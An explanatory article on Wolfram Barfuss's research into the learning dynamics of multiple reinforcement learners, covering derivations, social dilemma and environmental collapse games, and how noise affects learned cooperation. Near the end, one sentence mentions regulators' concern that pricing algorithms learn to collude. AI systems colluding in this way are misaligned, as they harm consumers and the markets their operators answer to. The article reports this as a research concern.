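# Wolfram Barfuss on collective reinforcement learning dynamics and multi-agent AI risks

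## Barfuss's career and his equations for agents that learn together

Wolfram Barfuss is a physicist by training who works on sustainability. He holds the Argelander professorship for Integrated System Modeling for Sustainability Transitions at the University of Bonn. He mainly studies what happens when several agents learn by trial and error at the same time in an environment that their own actions change, and under what conditions they come to cooperate. He writes equations of motion for the learning, roughly as a physicist would for moving bodies, and looks for where it settles, cycles or becomes chaotic. The equations start from algorithms that computer scientists use for artificial learners. This approach is called collective reinforcement learning dynamics. Many of his papers on climate and shared resources use other methods instead, such as models of social networks. He is also a co-author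 of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI".

Barfuss studied physics at Erlangen-Nuremberg, with electives in philosophy and economics, and spent half a year as a visitor in the computer science department of University College London. According to his CV of February 2024, he worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research from June 2015 to July 2019, and received his doctorate in theoretical physics from Humboldt University Berlin at the end of that period. He then held short appointments at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig and the School of Mathematics in Leeds, spent almost two years at the Tübingen AI Center, and moved to Bonn in February 2023. The CV also lists direct funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation, in 2022 and again from 2024. He appears to hold the same post in Bonn still. His profile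 page at the university's Center for Development Research (ZEF), *Wolfram Barfuss*, includes publications from 2025 and still lists him in the tenure-track Argelander chair.

Barfuss came to learning agents through climate research. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics and decision paradigms in social-ecological dilemmas* (2019), he starts from the premise that societies need collective action to avoid dangerous tipping elements, and asks how to model people and ecosystems together mathematically. He proposed borrowing the agent-environment interface, in which an agent acts, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward. In an earlier model of his, resource users learned from one another on a social network. Modellers have studied that kind of copying extensively, and the University of Bonn's announcement of his appointment, *Investigating Collective Action*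 (2023), describes the search for other mechanisms as part of his programme. Learning from one's own results is an obvious candidate. The "intelligent actors" he has in mind include states, cities and companies as well as households.

### A small game

A single two-player game illustrates all the basic ideas. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths took it from earlier work as a test case in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2019). Each agent either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each receives 3; if both defect, each receives 2. If only one defects, the defector receives 10 and the cooperator nothing. Each agent receives more by defecting, whatever the other does (10 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), but if both defect, each receives 2 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each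 actor gains by acting selfishly, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

The game can be extended by giving the environment a second state, in which mutual cooperation has a payoff of 4, mutual defection has a payoff of 1 and the other payoffs are unchanged. After each round, the environment switches state with a probability of 10 per cent if the agents chose the same action and 90 per cent if they chose differently. The extended game is a stochastic game, meaning one with several environmental states in which the players' actions affect the chance of moving between them.

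Neither agent knows any of these numbers. Each has to find out by reinforcement learning, that is, by trying actions and noting over time which ones bring the most reward. An agent keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each state, and it has a strategy, the probabilities with which it picks each action in each state. After every round it computes a temporal-difference error, the gap between what it expected and what it received plus what it now expects:

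error = (1 − γ) × reward + γ × estimated value of the next state − old estimate

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the agent values future rewards. It can determine whether an experience raises or lowers the agent's estimate of an action's value. Suppose an agent cooperates in the first state, expecting a value of 3. The other agent defects, so the reward is 0, and the environment moves to the second state, which the agent values at 4. With γ at 0.45, the error is 0 + 0.45 × 4 − 3 = −1.2, so the agent lowers its estimate for cooperation. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 3 = +0.6, so the agent raises it. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the error that the agent adds to its estimate. With α at 0.1, the error of −1.2 lowers the estimate from 3 to 2.88.

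### Taking the chance out

To get from estimates to a strategy, the agent gives each action a weight of exp(β × estimate) and divides by the sum of the weights. The parameter β, the intensity of choice, governs how strongly the agent favours the action that currently looks best; with a low β it goes on exploring. Since the estimate sits in an exponent, adding α × error to it multiplies the action's weight by exp(α × β × error). The estimates and the strategy therefore move together, and one rule covers both:

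new probability = old probability × exp(α × β × error) ÷ (sum of the same product over all actions)

So far this is only the ordinary algorithm in different notation, and it is noisy because it calculates each error from a single round. If the other agent defects one time in ten, the defection comes early in some runs and late in others, so two runs from the same starting point diverge.

Barfuss and colleagues then have all agents hold their strategies fixed for K rounds and store what happens. The agents update only afterwards, using the average error for each action in each state over the whole batch. With K = 1, they learn as before. As K grows, random fluctuations average out, and as K goes to infinity, the sample average becomes an exact expectation that weights every action of the other agents and every possible next state by its true probability. This deterministic limit requires an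 environment without dead ends, because an agent that never returned to a state could not fill in the averages for it.

Three terms in the error change. The reward becomes the average reward of an action against the others' current strategies. The estimated value of the next state becomes its true value, found by solving a set of linear equations, one for each state. The old estimate becomes ln(probability) ÷ β, which comes from inverting the weighting rule (a constant drops out when the probabilities are normalised). After this last replacement, the equations no longer contain the estimates, and the next strategies depend only on the current ones.

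For example, suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probability 0.50 each, and their average errors are +0.2 and −0.2. If β and the learning rate are both 1, the exponent is the learning rate times the error. The first action gets 0.50 × exp(0.2) = 0.611 and the second gets 0.50 × exp(−0.2) = 0.409. These sum to 1.020, so the first action's new probability is 0.611 ÷ 1.020, or about 0.60. A second update with the same errors would raise it to 0.69. But the errors will change because the two agents' learning is coupled. The other agent has also updated, and what an action earns depends on what that agent does.

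The logarithmic term enters the error with a minus sign, so rarer actions get a larger bonus. At β = 5, an action with probability 0.01 gains 0.92 and one with probability 0.99 gains 0.002. The term pulls every strategy back towards equal probabilities for all actions, and Barfuss and colleagues describe it as forgetting.

Others had already written learning as equations of motion. In 1997 Börgers and Sarin showed that a very simple learning rule becomes, in the limit of small time steps, the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, which describe how a type spreads in a population when it does better than average. In 2003 Sato and Crutchfield, and independently Tuyls and colleagues, arrived at identical equations for a more capable learner. Nearly all the physics research that followed studied a single payoff table that never changes, though computer scientists had already built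 some versions for changing environments with several states. The 2019 paper added a general method for deriving deterministic equations from an existing temporal-difference algorithm, with discounting and any number of states.

The paper applies the method to three standard algorithms, which differ mainly in how they value the next state. Q-learning uses the value of the best action there. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the value of the action the agent actually takes. Actor-critic learning keeps a separate table of state values and uses it to evaluate actions. In the deterministic limit, Q-learning and SARSA have a forgetting term, but actor-critic learning does not.

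### Fixed points, cycles and chaos

The first test game resembles a series of penalty kicks. The keeper scores a point by guessing the side of the kick correctly, and the kicker scores one if the keeper guesses wrong. The first agent's choices determine when the two swap roles. If both agents pick sides evenly at random, each earns an average of 0.5 per round. With γ at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.02, Q-learning and SARSA reach this random strategy after about 600 steps and stay there. At a learning rate of 0.8, they overshoot it and keep circling it indefinitely, though their average reward remains about 0.5.

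The actor-critic learners behave quite differently. At the low learning rate their motion looks chaotic, and the paper backs this up with the largest Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how fast two almost identical starts move apart, which is above zero. At the high rate they end in a corner where the first agent wins every round. The second agent's errors point away from the corner, but a rule that multiplies old probabilities cannot revive an action whose probability is zero. (Strictly speaking the rule never brings a probability all the way to zero. A computer's rounding does the rest.)

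The second test is the two-state dilemma from above. Exploiting a cooperator yields 10, so two agents who take turns, one exploiting in the first state and the other in the second, average 5 each, while steady cooperation yields only 3 or 4. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that the game therefore tests coordination more than cooperation. With γ at 0.45, Q-learners settle well below 5 and SARSA learners almost at 5. Actor-critic learners reach exact turn-taking from one starting point and permanent mutual defection from another. Their missing forgetting term, which hurt in the penalty game, can therefore help here.

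Starting points matter even more in the next experiment, which varies γ. All three algorithms learn to take turns once γ passes a critical value if the agents begin with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, but none comes close at any γ if every probability begins at exactly 0.50. The paper leaves the matter for later research, but symmetry is the likely reason. Two identical agents with identical strategies in a symmetric game receive identical errors, so without chance they stay identical and cannot take turns. Real learners would break the tie within a few rounds, so the failure comes from the equations rather than the learners they represent.

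A last variant removes the gain from turn-taking, so that the main difficulty is cooperation. The agents then learn to cooperate in the stochastic game if γ is large enough, but not when they play either state's game on its own. Barfuss built on this in his later game about a shared environment that can collapse.

### What the idealised agent knows

The 2019 paper left open how closely the equations match a learner with finite experience. Barfuss answers this in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* (2021, in the journal's 2022 volume), where he also considers what kind of description the equations give. He starts from the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the problem a mind solves, the algorithm that solves it, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Barfuss places the learning equations between problem and algorithm.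 The problem level is the game with its equilibria, where every player is rational and assumes the others are too. The algorithm level consists of concrete programs that store and process experience. The level between them is useful because a list of equilibria doesn't show which one the agents will reach, and noise in a raw simulation obscures the path they take.

To connect the equations to a working algorithm, Barfuss built one that follows the procedure assumed in the derivation. It holds the strategy fixed for a batch of K steps, collects rewards and state changes, and keeps two tables of estimates, one for acting and one for working out values within the batch. He compared the algorithm with the equations in a one-agent problem with a safe and a risky action, where safe play is optimal. With K = 50, the algorithm never learned to play safe in the good state. With K = 500 it did, but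 by a different path from the one the equations give. With K = 5,000 the two paths nearly coincided. The errors in estimated rewards and state changes shrink in proportion to 1/√K, as is usual for sampling, but the errors in long-run values shrink more slowly, especially where the environment rarely changes state.

The equations' resting points resemble an equilibrium from behavioural game theory in which players choose better actions more often but not always. Barfuss conjectures that, for very large β, stable resting points are equilibria of the stochastic game in the usual sense, where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. He leaves the proof to later work.

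The idealised agent has a perfect model of the environment and knows the exact probabilities with which every other agent currently acts. It does not know how the others learn or foresee that its own update will change theirs. Barfuss concludes that his equations need a new label. He derived them from learners that build no model and ignore one another, but in the limit they describe learners that have a model and take everyone's current behaviour into account.

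Barfuss also describes the same assumption in terms of memory, summarising a short 2020 paper on his publications page as showing that the equations model agents "with an infinite memory batch". In *Learning dynamics*, a chapter of his 2024/2025 course at Bonn, he adds that the equations can describe agents that gather experience much faster than they change their strategies, or investors who split their money across actions in proportion to their strategy instead of picking one action at a time. He also argues there that plain trial-and-error simulations are implausible as models of people, because people build models of the world and do not forget each experience after using it once. That is a fair point, though a perfect model of everyone else's behaviour is hardly realistic either.

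The equations exclude, by construction, the noise that comes from finite experience, which later work by Barfuss and a colleague found can favour cooperation. The method also uses tables with one entry for each action in each state, and Barfuss says that neither the equations nor his batch algorithm scale to more complex environments. The derivation does not cover generalisation to new situations, for which modern systems use neural networks.

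A third omission emerged later. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) compared the deterministic equations with ordinary Q-learning, which updates after every round. The test was a one-state Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one agent exploits the other. In this setting, the deterministic equations take both agents to a cooperation probability of about 0.23 within a few hundred steps, whatever the value of γ. Ordinary Q-learning did not behave this way. In one run with γ at 0.8, the agents started at cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and settled into what looked like stable mutual cooperation for about two million steps. Then cooperation broke down, and the agents eventually fell into oscillations that never ended.

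The cause is that ordinary Q-learning revises only the estimate of the action just played. An agent that nearly always defects rarely updates its estimate of cooperation, so it responds late when the other agent changes, and the other responds late in turn. Infinite batches hide this effect because they contain every action many times, which keeps all estimates equally up to date. Goll and colleagues wrote new equations in which each estimate moves in proportion to how often the agent plays that action. The resting point is the same as before, but with their settings it becomes unstable once γ exceeds about 0.75, and the agents oscillate instead. The 2019 equations are still correct for the batch learners they were derived to describe, but their results apply most directly to agents with a long memory or a good model. Applying them to a step-by-step learner requires a separate check.

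### The software

Barfuss's group maintains the equations as an open-source Python package, pyCRLD. According to its documentation, BarfussLab's *Collective Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Python*, the motive was that ordinary simulations of several learners are noisy, slow, wasteful of data and sometimes hard to explain. The user specifies a game and a type of learner, and the package computes the average errors and updates the strategies. Runs are short; in an example from the course chapter, two agents settle after about 150 updates.

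The package also draws flow plots, in which each axis shows one agent's probability of cooperating and arrows show the direction of learning at each point. The example in the documentation is a milder dilemma than the one above. Each agent gets a reward of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator gets −0.5, so defecting is better only against a defector. The arrows lead to full cooperation from some starting strategies and to full defection from others. The starting points that lead to a given stable outcome form its basin of attraction. Estimating the size of a basin from ordinary simulations would require repeated noisy runs from many starting points, while the example plot uses only a nine-by-nine grid.

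## Cooperation when a shared environment can collapse

Before Barfuss turned to learning agents, he modelled people who copy one another. In a model that he published with Donges, Wiedermann and Lucht in *Earth System Dynamics* in 2017, each user owns a renewable stock, such as a patch of forest, and harvests it with either a small, sustainable effort or a large one that runs it down. The users form a social network. From time to time, one of them looks at a neighbour who harvests differently, and either replaces that tie with one to someone who harvests the same way or compares harvests and tends to copy the more successful approach. Whether the stocks collapse depends largely on how often users do this relative to how fast the stocks grow. Heavy harvesting yields more at first, so users who compare often will copy it while the stocks are still full. If they compare rarely, the heavy harvesters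 have already depleted their stocks, and the sustainable users look more successful. Collapse also depends on how readily users rewire their ties, and when some users own richer stocks than others, it sets in at different values of these social parameters.

The stocks in that model are private, and the actors don't look ahead. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), Barfuss, Donges and colleagues put all actors in one environment that can collapse and let them value future rewards.

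The environment is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, the agents play a public goods game in which each cooperator contributes an amount c. The game multiplies the total by a factor r and divides it equally among all agents, including defectors. *Dynamic Interactions*, a chapter of Barfuss's Bonn course (2024), works through a two-agent version with c = 5 and r = 1.2. If both cooperate, each receives 1, and if both defect, each receives 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 2 and the defector gains 3.

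The probability of collapse in a round also rises in proportion to the share of actors who defect, from zero if none do to q_c if all do. In the round of the collapse and in every degraded round after it, each actor receives a fixed amount m, normally negative, whatever anyone does. The environment recovers with probability p_r per round.

According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the actors stand for cities, states or unions of states, and cooperation stands for policies such as cutting emissions. The actors respond only to the current state of the environment. They cannot make agreements or reward or punish one another for past behaviour. In an exercise that accompanies the chapter, also titled *Dynamic Interactions*, Barfuss explains that he sets these limits to isolate the effect of a shared environment in cases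 where anonymity or scale rules out reciprocity.

### Greed and fear

An agent can have two reasons to defect in this game. Barfuss calls the reason greed if defecting is better for the agent when the other cooperates, and fear if it is better when the other defects. For any γ, his formulas give the value of m at which each reason disappears. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) later used m = −5, q_c = 0.2 and p_r = 0.01 for two agents, and these settings make the numbers easiest to follow.

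If the other agent cooperates, cooperating yields 1, while defecting yields 3 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, an average of 2.2. Defecting therefore gains 1.2 in the current round, but it carries a 10 per cent risk of a collapse that lasts 100 rounds on average and lowers the payoff by 6 per round (from 1 to −5). With a discount factor of γ, the later losses from a collapse total 6γ ÷ (1 − 0.99γ). At γ = 0.5 they total about 5.9, so the expected loss is 0.59, less than the gain of 1.2. At γ = 0.75 they total about 17.5, and the expected loss of 1.75 exceeds the gain. The expected loss equals the gain at γ ≈ 0.67.

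If the other agent defects, an agent that cooperates gives up 1.3 in the current round and lowers the probability of collapse from 0.2 to 0.1. But avoiding collapse is worth less than when the other agent cooperates, because a prosperous round in which both defect yields −1 on average and prosperity will probably end soon anyway. At γ = 0.75, the future benefit of cooperating is only about 0.74. It reaches 1.3, enough to offset the loss, at γ ≈ 0.91.

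Below 0.67, the game is a tragedy of the commons, in which defecting is always better for the individual, although both agents would do better if they both cooperated. Between 0.67 and 0.91, it is a coordination problem, in which each agent does best by matching the other's choice. Above 0.91, greed and fear are both gone, and the game becomes the "comedy" of the title, in which cooperating is best whatever the other agent does.

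For the global environment, Barfuss treats each round as a year. He sets q_c at 0.02, based on an estimate that business as usual leaves about 50 years to avert a collapse, and p_r at 0.0001, for a recovery time of ten thousand years. With m again at −5, greed disappears at γ ≈ 0.970 and fear at γ ≈ 0.995, or annual discount rates of roughly 3 and 0.5 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how the damage from a collapse compares with the cost of preventing it.

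### Where caring for the future fails

Barfuss and colleagues also found that even strong concern for the future does not produce the comedy under some conditions, such as when the collapse is too mild. If m is −3 and the other settings stay the same, an agent facing a permanent defector averages about −2.92 per round in the long run by cooperating and −2.89 by defecting. Fear therefore remains however close γ comes to 1, and mutual defection stays stable.

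Quick recovery has a similar effect. With m back at −5 and p_r raised to 0.5, a collapse lasts two rounds on average. An agent that permanently exploits a cooperator then averages 1 per round over the long run, the same as it would get by cooperating. If recovery is any faster, exploitation yields more than cooperation even for an agent that values later rewards as much as sooner ones, so the problem remains a tragedy at every γ.

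The number of actors matters even more. In a large group of N actors, a defector saves almost the whole cost c, because it would get back only a tiny share of its own contribution, but it adds only q_c ÷ N to the probability of collapse. To deter it, the impact of a collapse on each actor has to grow in proportion to N. With γ at 0.9 and the other settings as before, an impact of about −0.9 removes greed between two agents, but a hundred agents require about −265. The 2020 paper expresses this as a critical impact per actor, meaning the impact divided by N, which settles at a fixed value as the group grows. That value does not depend on r, the benefit of pooling contributions, which researchers usually regard as the source of the dilemma. Cooperation through the environment alone is therefore much easier among a few large blocs than among many small states.

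The same reasoning helps explain the 2020 paper's warning that polarised beliefs about human-caused climate change can threaten global agreements. An actor that does not believe its conduct affects the risk behaves as if q_c were zero, and without that risk the game is an ordinary social dilemma in which an actor always does better by defecting.

### How the learners get there

In the coordination range, the formulas do not determine which of the two stable outcomes a group will reach. To find out, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues ran the learning equations, in the actor-critic version without the forgetting term, from 250 random starting strategies at each of 31 values of γ. Below about 0.7 the agents ended in full defection, and above about 0.85 in full cooperation. In between, both outcomes were stable, and which one the agents reached depended on their starting strategies. This is a critical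 transition, an abrupt change in collective behaviour caused by a small change in a parameter. Individual runs end in either full defection or full cooperation, and the average level of cooperation rises smoothly with γ only because the basin of attraction of cooperation grows.

The range of 0.7 to 0.85 is narrower than the 0.67 to 0.91 that follows from the formulas, probably because basins shrink gradually. For example, mutual defection is still stable at γ = 0.87, but few starting points lead there.

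Agents that start near the edge of a basin can seem to settle long before they reach their final behaviour. In *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, Barfuss (2024) sets γ at 0.75 and starts one agent with a cooperation probability of 0.95 in the prosperous state. Both agents end up defecting if the other starts at 0.1647584, but cooperating if it starts at 0.1647587. The two runs are practically indistinguishable for a long time. They seem to settle after about 180 steps, stay put for more than 200, and then separate. Both have approached an unstable resting point, called a saddle, where each agent cooperates with a probability a little above 0.6 and neither action is better than the other. The learning rule changes a strategy only to the extent that the errors of the two actions differ, so the strategies hardly change near the saddle.

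Learning also slows down as γ approaches the threshold. At around 0.75 it takes about twice as long as at low values, and about ten times as long as at high ones. Physicists call this critical slowing down, and the cause here is similar. Near the threshold, neither action has much advantage over a large part of the strategy space. Some of the contrast with high γ comes from the set-up, because the agents in these runs valued the sum of their discounted rewards instead of the average. This multiplies the errors by 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which makes each learning step four times as large at γ = 0.75 and twenty times as large at 0.95. Learning is slower at 0.75 than at low γ despite the larger steps.

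In another experiment, Barfuss and colleagues changed γ while the agents were still learning, raising it in small steps from 0.6 to almost 0.9 and then lowering it again. The agents switched from defection to cooperation when γ reached about 0.83, but on the way down they kept cooperating until it fell to 0.7. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. At γ = 0.75, for example, a group cooperates only if it was previously more patient. If the result carries over to real groups, a temporary increase in concern for the future could have a lasting effect on cooperation.

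Barfuss used SARSA agents for the hysteresis run because their forgetting term keeps them exploring, whereas actor-critic agents get stuck once they are certain of a choice. According to the formulas, an agent that never explores would continue to defect against a defector up to γ ≈ 0.91, which is beyond the end of the run. The switch at 0.83 therefore seems to depend on agents occasionally trying cooperation. The exact thresholds depend on this type of learner and its settings, but the gap between them exists because there are two stable outcomes.

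### A different environment

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, help check how far these results depend on the particular game. Their group is separate from Barfuss's but not wholly independent, since Geng and Chen had earlier written a paper with him. They prove a general condition for both Q-learning and actor-critic learning. A combination of strategies is stable if, in every situation, each agent's prescribed action brings it strictly more long-term reward than any alternative while the others keep to their strategies.

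One of their applications is a donation game with two states. An agent that cooperates pays c, and the other agent receives b_A in the productive state A or b_B in the degraded state B. If both cooperate, the next round takes place in A. If either defects, it takes place in B. When agents rarely explore, cooperation in both states is stable if

γ > c ÷ (b_A − b_B)

With c = 1, b_A = 3 and b_B = 1, the condition is γ > 0.5. Two agents who always cooperate each receive 3 − 1 = 2 in every round. If one of them defects once, it saves the cost and receives 3. The next round takes place in B, where cooperation yields 1 − 1 = 0, and then both return to A. The defector gains 1 now and loses 2 a round later, so the discounted loss exceeds the gain if 2γ > 1.

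As in Barfuss's game, each agent weighs a saving now against damage to the environment later. The formula here is simpler because the degradation is certain and one round of cooperation repairs it. Exploration raises the threshold somewhat, because one agent's random defection can waste the other's effort. If each agent picks an action at random 10 per cent of the time, the condition in the example becomes γ > 0.55.

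A second cooperative outcome, in which the agents cooperate in A but defect in B, has a lower threshold. It requires γ > c ÷ b_A, or one third in the example, because the punishment for a single defection is now a permanent stay in B for both agents. This also makes the outcome fragile, since a defection can be accidental. In simulations with γ at 0.999 and benefits of 5 and 2, agents that began by defecting learned to cooperate in both states, helped by random fluctuations in their learning.

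They needed that help because, when agents rarely explore, mutual defection in the donation game is stable at every γ. In Barfuss's game, mutual defection stops being stable if the agents are patient enough and the collapse is bad enough, because each cooperator lowers the risk of collapse even when everyone else defects. In the donation game, one defector is enough to degrade the environment, so a lone cooperator lowers its own payoff without protecting anything. The comedy therefore depends both on patience and on the assumption that one actor's restraint makes a difference by itself. That assumption is plausible for carbon emissions, where each tonne adds to the warming, but less so for a dam that fails if any one village neglects its section.

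Geng and colleagues also agree with the 2020 paper that cooperation is harder in large groups. In their public goods game with k players, contributions are multiplied by r_A in the good state and r_B in the bad one. If γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, cooperation in both states is stable only if k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B). With their values of 2.8 and 1.2, the right-hand side is at most 4.4, so cooperation in groups of five is unstable however patient the players are.

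Evolutionary models give similar results. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* notes that a changing environment can favour cooperation even when none of its states would do so alone. Those models rely on reciprocity, which a changing environment strengthens, whereas Barfuss's agents and those in Geng and colleagues' two-state games cooperate without it.

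### Patience as an assumption

An obvious objection is that the modeller sets the agents' patience, γ, and the agents only learn strategies suited to it. If patience largely decides whether a group cooperates, the model leaves much of cooperation unexplained, because it doesn't show where patience comes from.

Barfuss partly answers this objection in the course chapter, where he points out that the care for the future that helps a single decision-maker plan well also helps a group cooperate. An agent could therefore be patient for selfish reasons and cooperate as a by-product, so γ is not just another name for altruism. The objection is weaker still for artificial learners, because a designer chooses their γ. It is stronger for people and states, whose patience may depend on how their group is doing. *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems*, published in 2012, models a resource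 experiment. The model needed different discount factors for different rounds even though the resource and the composition of the groups were the same, and the paper links the differences to the users' social environment. Patience was also lower towards the end of the experiment, when little future remained, and cooperation declined with it. A model with a fixed γ leaves out this feedback from the group's circumstances to its members' patience.

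The model is also hard to read as trial and error, because the deterministic limit requires endless experience, which would have to include many collapses and recoveries. With the settings for the global environment, a single recovery takes ten thousand years, so no state could learn the value of m that way. The result makes sense only for actors who already have a good model of the danger.

The 2020 paper calls for experimental tests, but no one appears to have tried this exact game on people. In a related experiment, *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures*, Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues (2020) had 16 Chinese and 15 Spanish groups harvest a virtual forest for profit. Only one group from each country settled on the maximum sustainable yield. Participants drew on a stock that they could overexploit, so the experiment does not test Barfuss's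 thresholds. A direct test would need to control γ, for instance by ending the game after each round with a known probability, which gives players a reason to discount later rounds. The model predicts that groups in the middle range would split between near-full cooperation and near-full defection, and that groups that had cooperated would keep cooperating after the chance of another round fell.

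## How noise and incomplete information affect learning to cooperate

The agents in the collapse game cannot respond to one another's past behaviour, and their equations leave out chance. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, changed both conditions. Two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, remember what both did in the previous round, and can learn from a finite amount of experience. Each receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator receives T > 1, and the cooperator receives S < 0. The numbers below use T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, one of the paper's two sets of payoffs.

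An agent's strategy has to cover each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents learn with a variant of SARSA that uses simpler exploration than the earlier models. An agent normally takes the action with the higher estimate, but with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks one of the two actions at random. It therefore takes the action with the lower estimate with probability ε ÷ 2.

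### Three stable pairs

When exploration is rare, only three pairs of strategies are stable, and in each pair both agents use the same strategy. The simplest strategy is to always defect. An agent using grim trigger cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the previous round. An agent using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if the other agent cooperated and switches if the other defected, so it cooperates after mutual defection as well as after mutual cooperation.

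Two agents playing grim trigger can sustain cooperation only until one of them defects by accident while exploring. With ε at 0.01, this happens about once in 100 rounds. Both then defect until they cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 40,000 rounds. Over the long run, the pair cooperates in about one round in 400. If the agents play win-stay, lose-shift instead, both defect once after an accidental defection and then cooperate again.

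Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other agent's last action, is not stable among these learners. Geng and colleagues explain why using a donation game. An opponent who plays tit-for-tat responds only to what the agent does now, so the advantage of cooperating now is the same whatever happened in the last round. The agent therefore gains nothing by copying. It should always cooperate if it is patient enough for cooperation to be worthwhile, and always defect otherwise.

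Permanent defection is stable at every γ. For win-stay, lose-shift, Barfuss and Meylahn derive the condition

γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] ÷ [2(1 − ε)²]

Without exploration, this condition reduces to γ > T − 1. An agent that defects once gains T − 1, here 0.5, but in the next round both agents defect, so it receives 0 instead of 1. That loss, discounted by γ, outweighs the gain if γ is above 0.5. Exploration raises the threshold to about 0.51 at ε = 0.01 and 0.60 at ε = 0.1, because accidents make future cooperation less certain.

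If T is 2 or more, no γ is high enough to meet the condition. The test by Goll and colleagues used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are equivalent to T = 2 after rescaling mutual cooperation to 1 and mutual defection to 0. Win-stay, lose-shift would therefore not be stable there even if the agents had a memory.

Grim trigger requires less patience, but it becomes unstable when agents are too patient. At ε = 0.1, it is stable only for γ between about 0.38 and 0.90. Above this range, an agent in mutual defection does better by cooperating until the other agent happens to cooperate too, even though it loses 0.2 per round while it waits.

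### From stable to likely

A stable strategy is of little use if learners rarely find it. Barfuss and Meylahn first considered agents with perfect information and a learning rate of 1, which switch immediately to the best reply to each other's current strategy. With these agents, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of strategies lead to win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs and parameters.

Smaller learning steps make learning to cooperate much more likely. With γ at 0.99, the noise-free equations reached win-stay, lose-shift from at most 40 to 50 per cent of 250 random starting points when the learning rate and ε were both below about 0.1. Outside that range, more than half of the starting points led to permanent defection.

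Barfuss and Meylahn then replaced the infinite batch with finite ones of 2,048 and 4,096 rounds, with ε at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.3. The share of runs in win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80 per cent, about twice the best noise-free result. This took on the order of 10⁵ rounds, or only a few dozen updates. (The 80 per cent refers to runs and not to rounds. With ε at 0.1, even a pair that has settled on win-stay, lose-shift cooperates mutually in only about 82 per cent of rounds, because of accidents.)

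Learners that update after every round also ended up cooperating almost always, but they needed about 10⁶ rounds. They also had a lower exploration rate, a lower learning rate and a slightly lower γ, so batching alone does not explain the tenfold difference in speed. Barfuss and Meylahn see a trade-off between how reliably agents learn to cooperate and how long they take. They suspect that an early study by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation between learners partly because its runs were too short. The same trade-off matters to regulators who worry about pricing algorithms that learn to collude.

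Cooperation stayed high for many of the combinations of batch size, learning rate and exploration rate that Barfuss and Meylahn tried, with nearly all runs in win-stay, lose-shift after two million rounds. An exploration rate of 0.3 was too high for much cooperation, and very low rates slowed learning. Batch size had no consistent effect between 1,000 and 10,000, although 3,000 to 5,000 worked well with moderate learning and exploration rates.

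Even batches of thousands of rounds contain enough noise to matter. At ε = 0.1, two agents that always intend to defect both cooperate in only one round in 400, or about ten times in a batch of 4,096, so they have very few experiences from which to estimate what to do after mutual cooperation.

### When noise favours cooperation

Barfuss and Meylahn suspected that noise moves agents out of defection more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift, but they had no theory of the fluctuations. Geng and colleagues develop one for a simpler case, a one-shot Stag Hunt, a coordination problem like the middle range of the collapse game. An agent receives 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Agents that started by defecting switched to cooperation sooner with smaller batches and stayed in defection with large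 ones.

Noise causes switches in both directions, so what matters is which switch is easier. Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, with T and S as before. For rare exploration and a batch of B rounds, Geng and colleagues find that the rates fall off roughly as

defection to cooperation: exp[−(B ÷ α) × (P − S)² ÷ (R − S)²]

cooperation to defection: exp[−(B ÷ α) × (R − T)² ÷ (T − P)²]

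In each exponent, the numerator reflects how much an agent loses by changing its action alone, and the denominator reflects how widely the payoff of the untried action varies. An agent that rarely cooperates will sometimes do so just when the other agent also cooperates. It then receives 4 instead of 0, and a few such coincidences in one batch can make cooperation look better than it is. With the payoffs above, the factor multiplying B ÷ α is 1/16 for leaving defection and 4 for leaving cooperation. Agents therefore leave defection far more readily than cooperation and spend most of their time cooperating.

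Geng and colleagues prove that noise favours cooperation in this game whenever cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against an opponent who cooperates half the time. The condition is R + S > T + P, which holds here because 4 + 0 > 2 + 1. With other payoffs, such as R = 7, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 3, mutual cooperation is still the best outcome for both players, but the factors become about 0.18 for leaving defection and 0.11 for leaving cooperation, so noise favours defection.

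The claim that noise promotes cooperation is therefore too general. Barfuss and Meylahn tested two mild dilemmas, with T at 1.5 or 1.25 and a loss of at most 0.25 for an exploited agent. Their result may not hold in harsher dilemmas. They also say the result may depend on their type of exploration.

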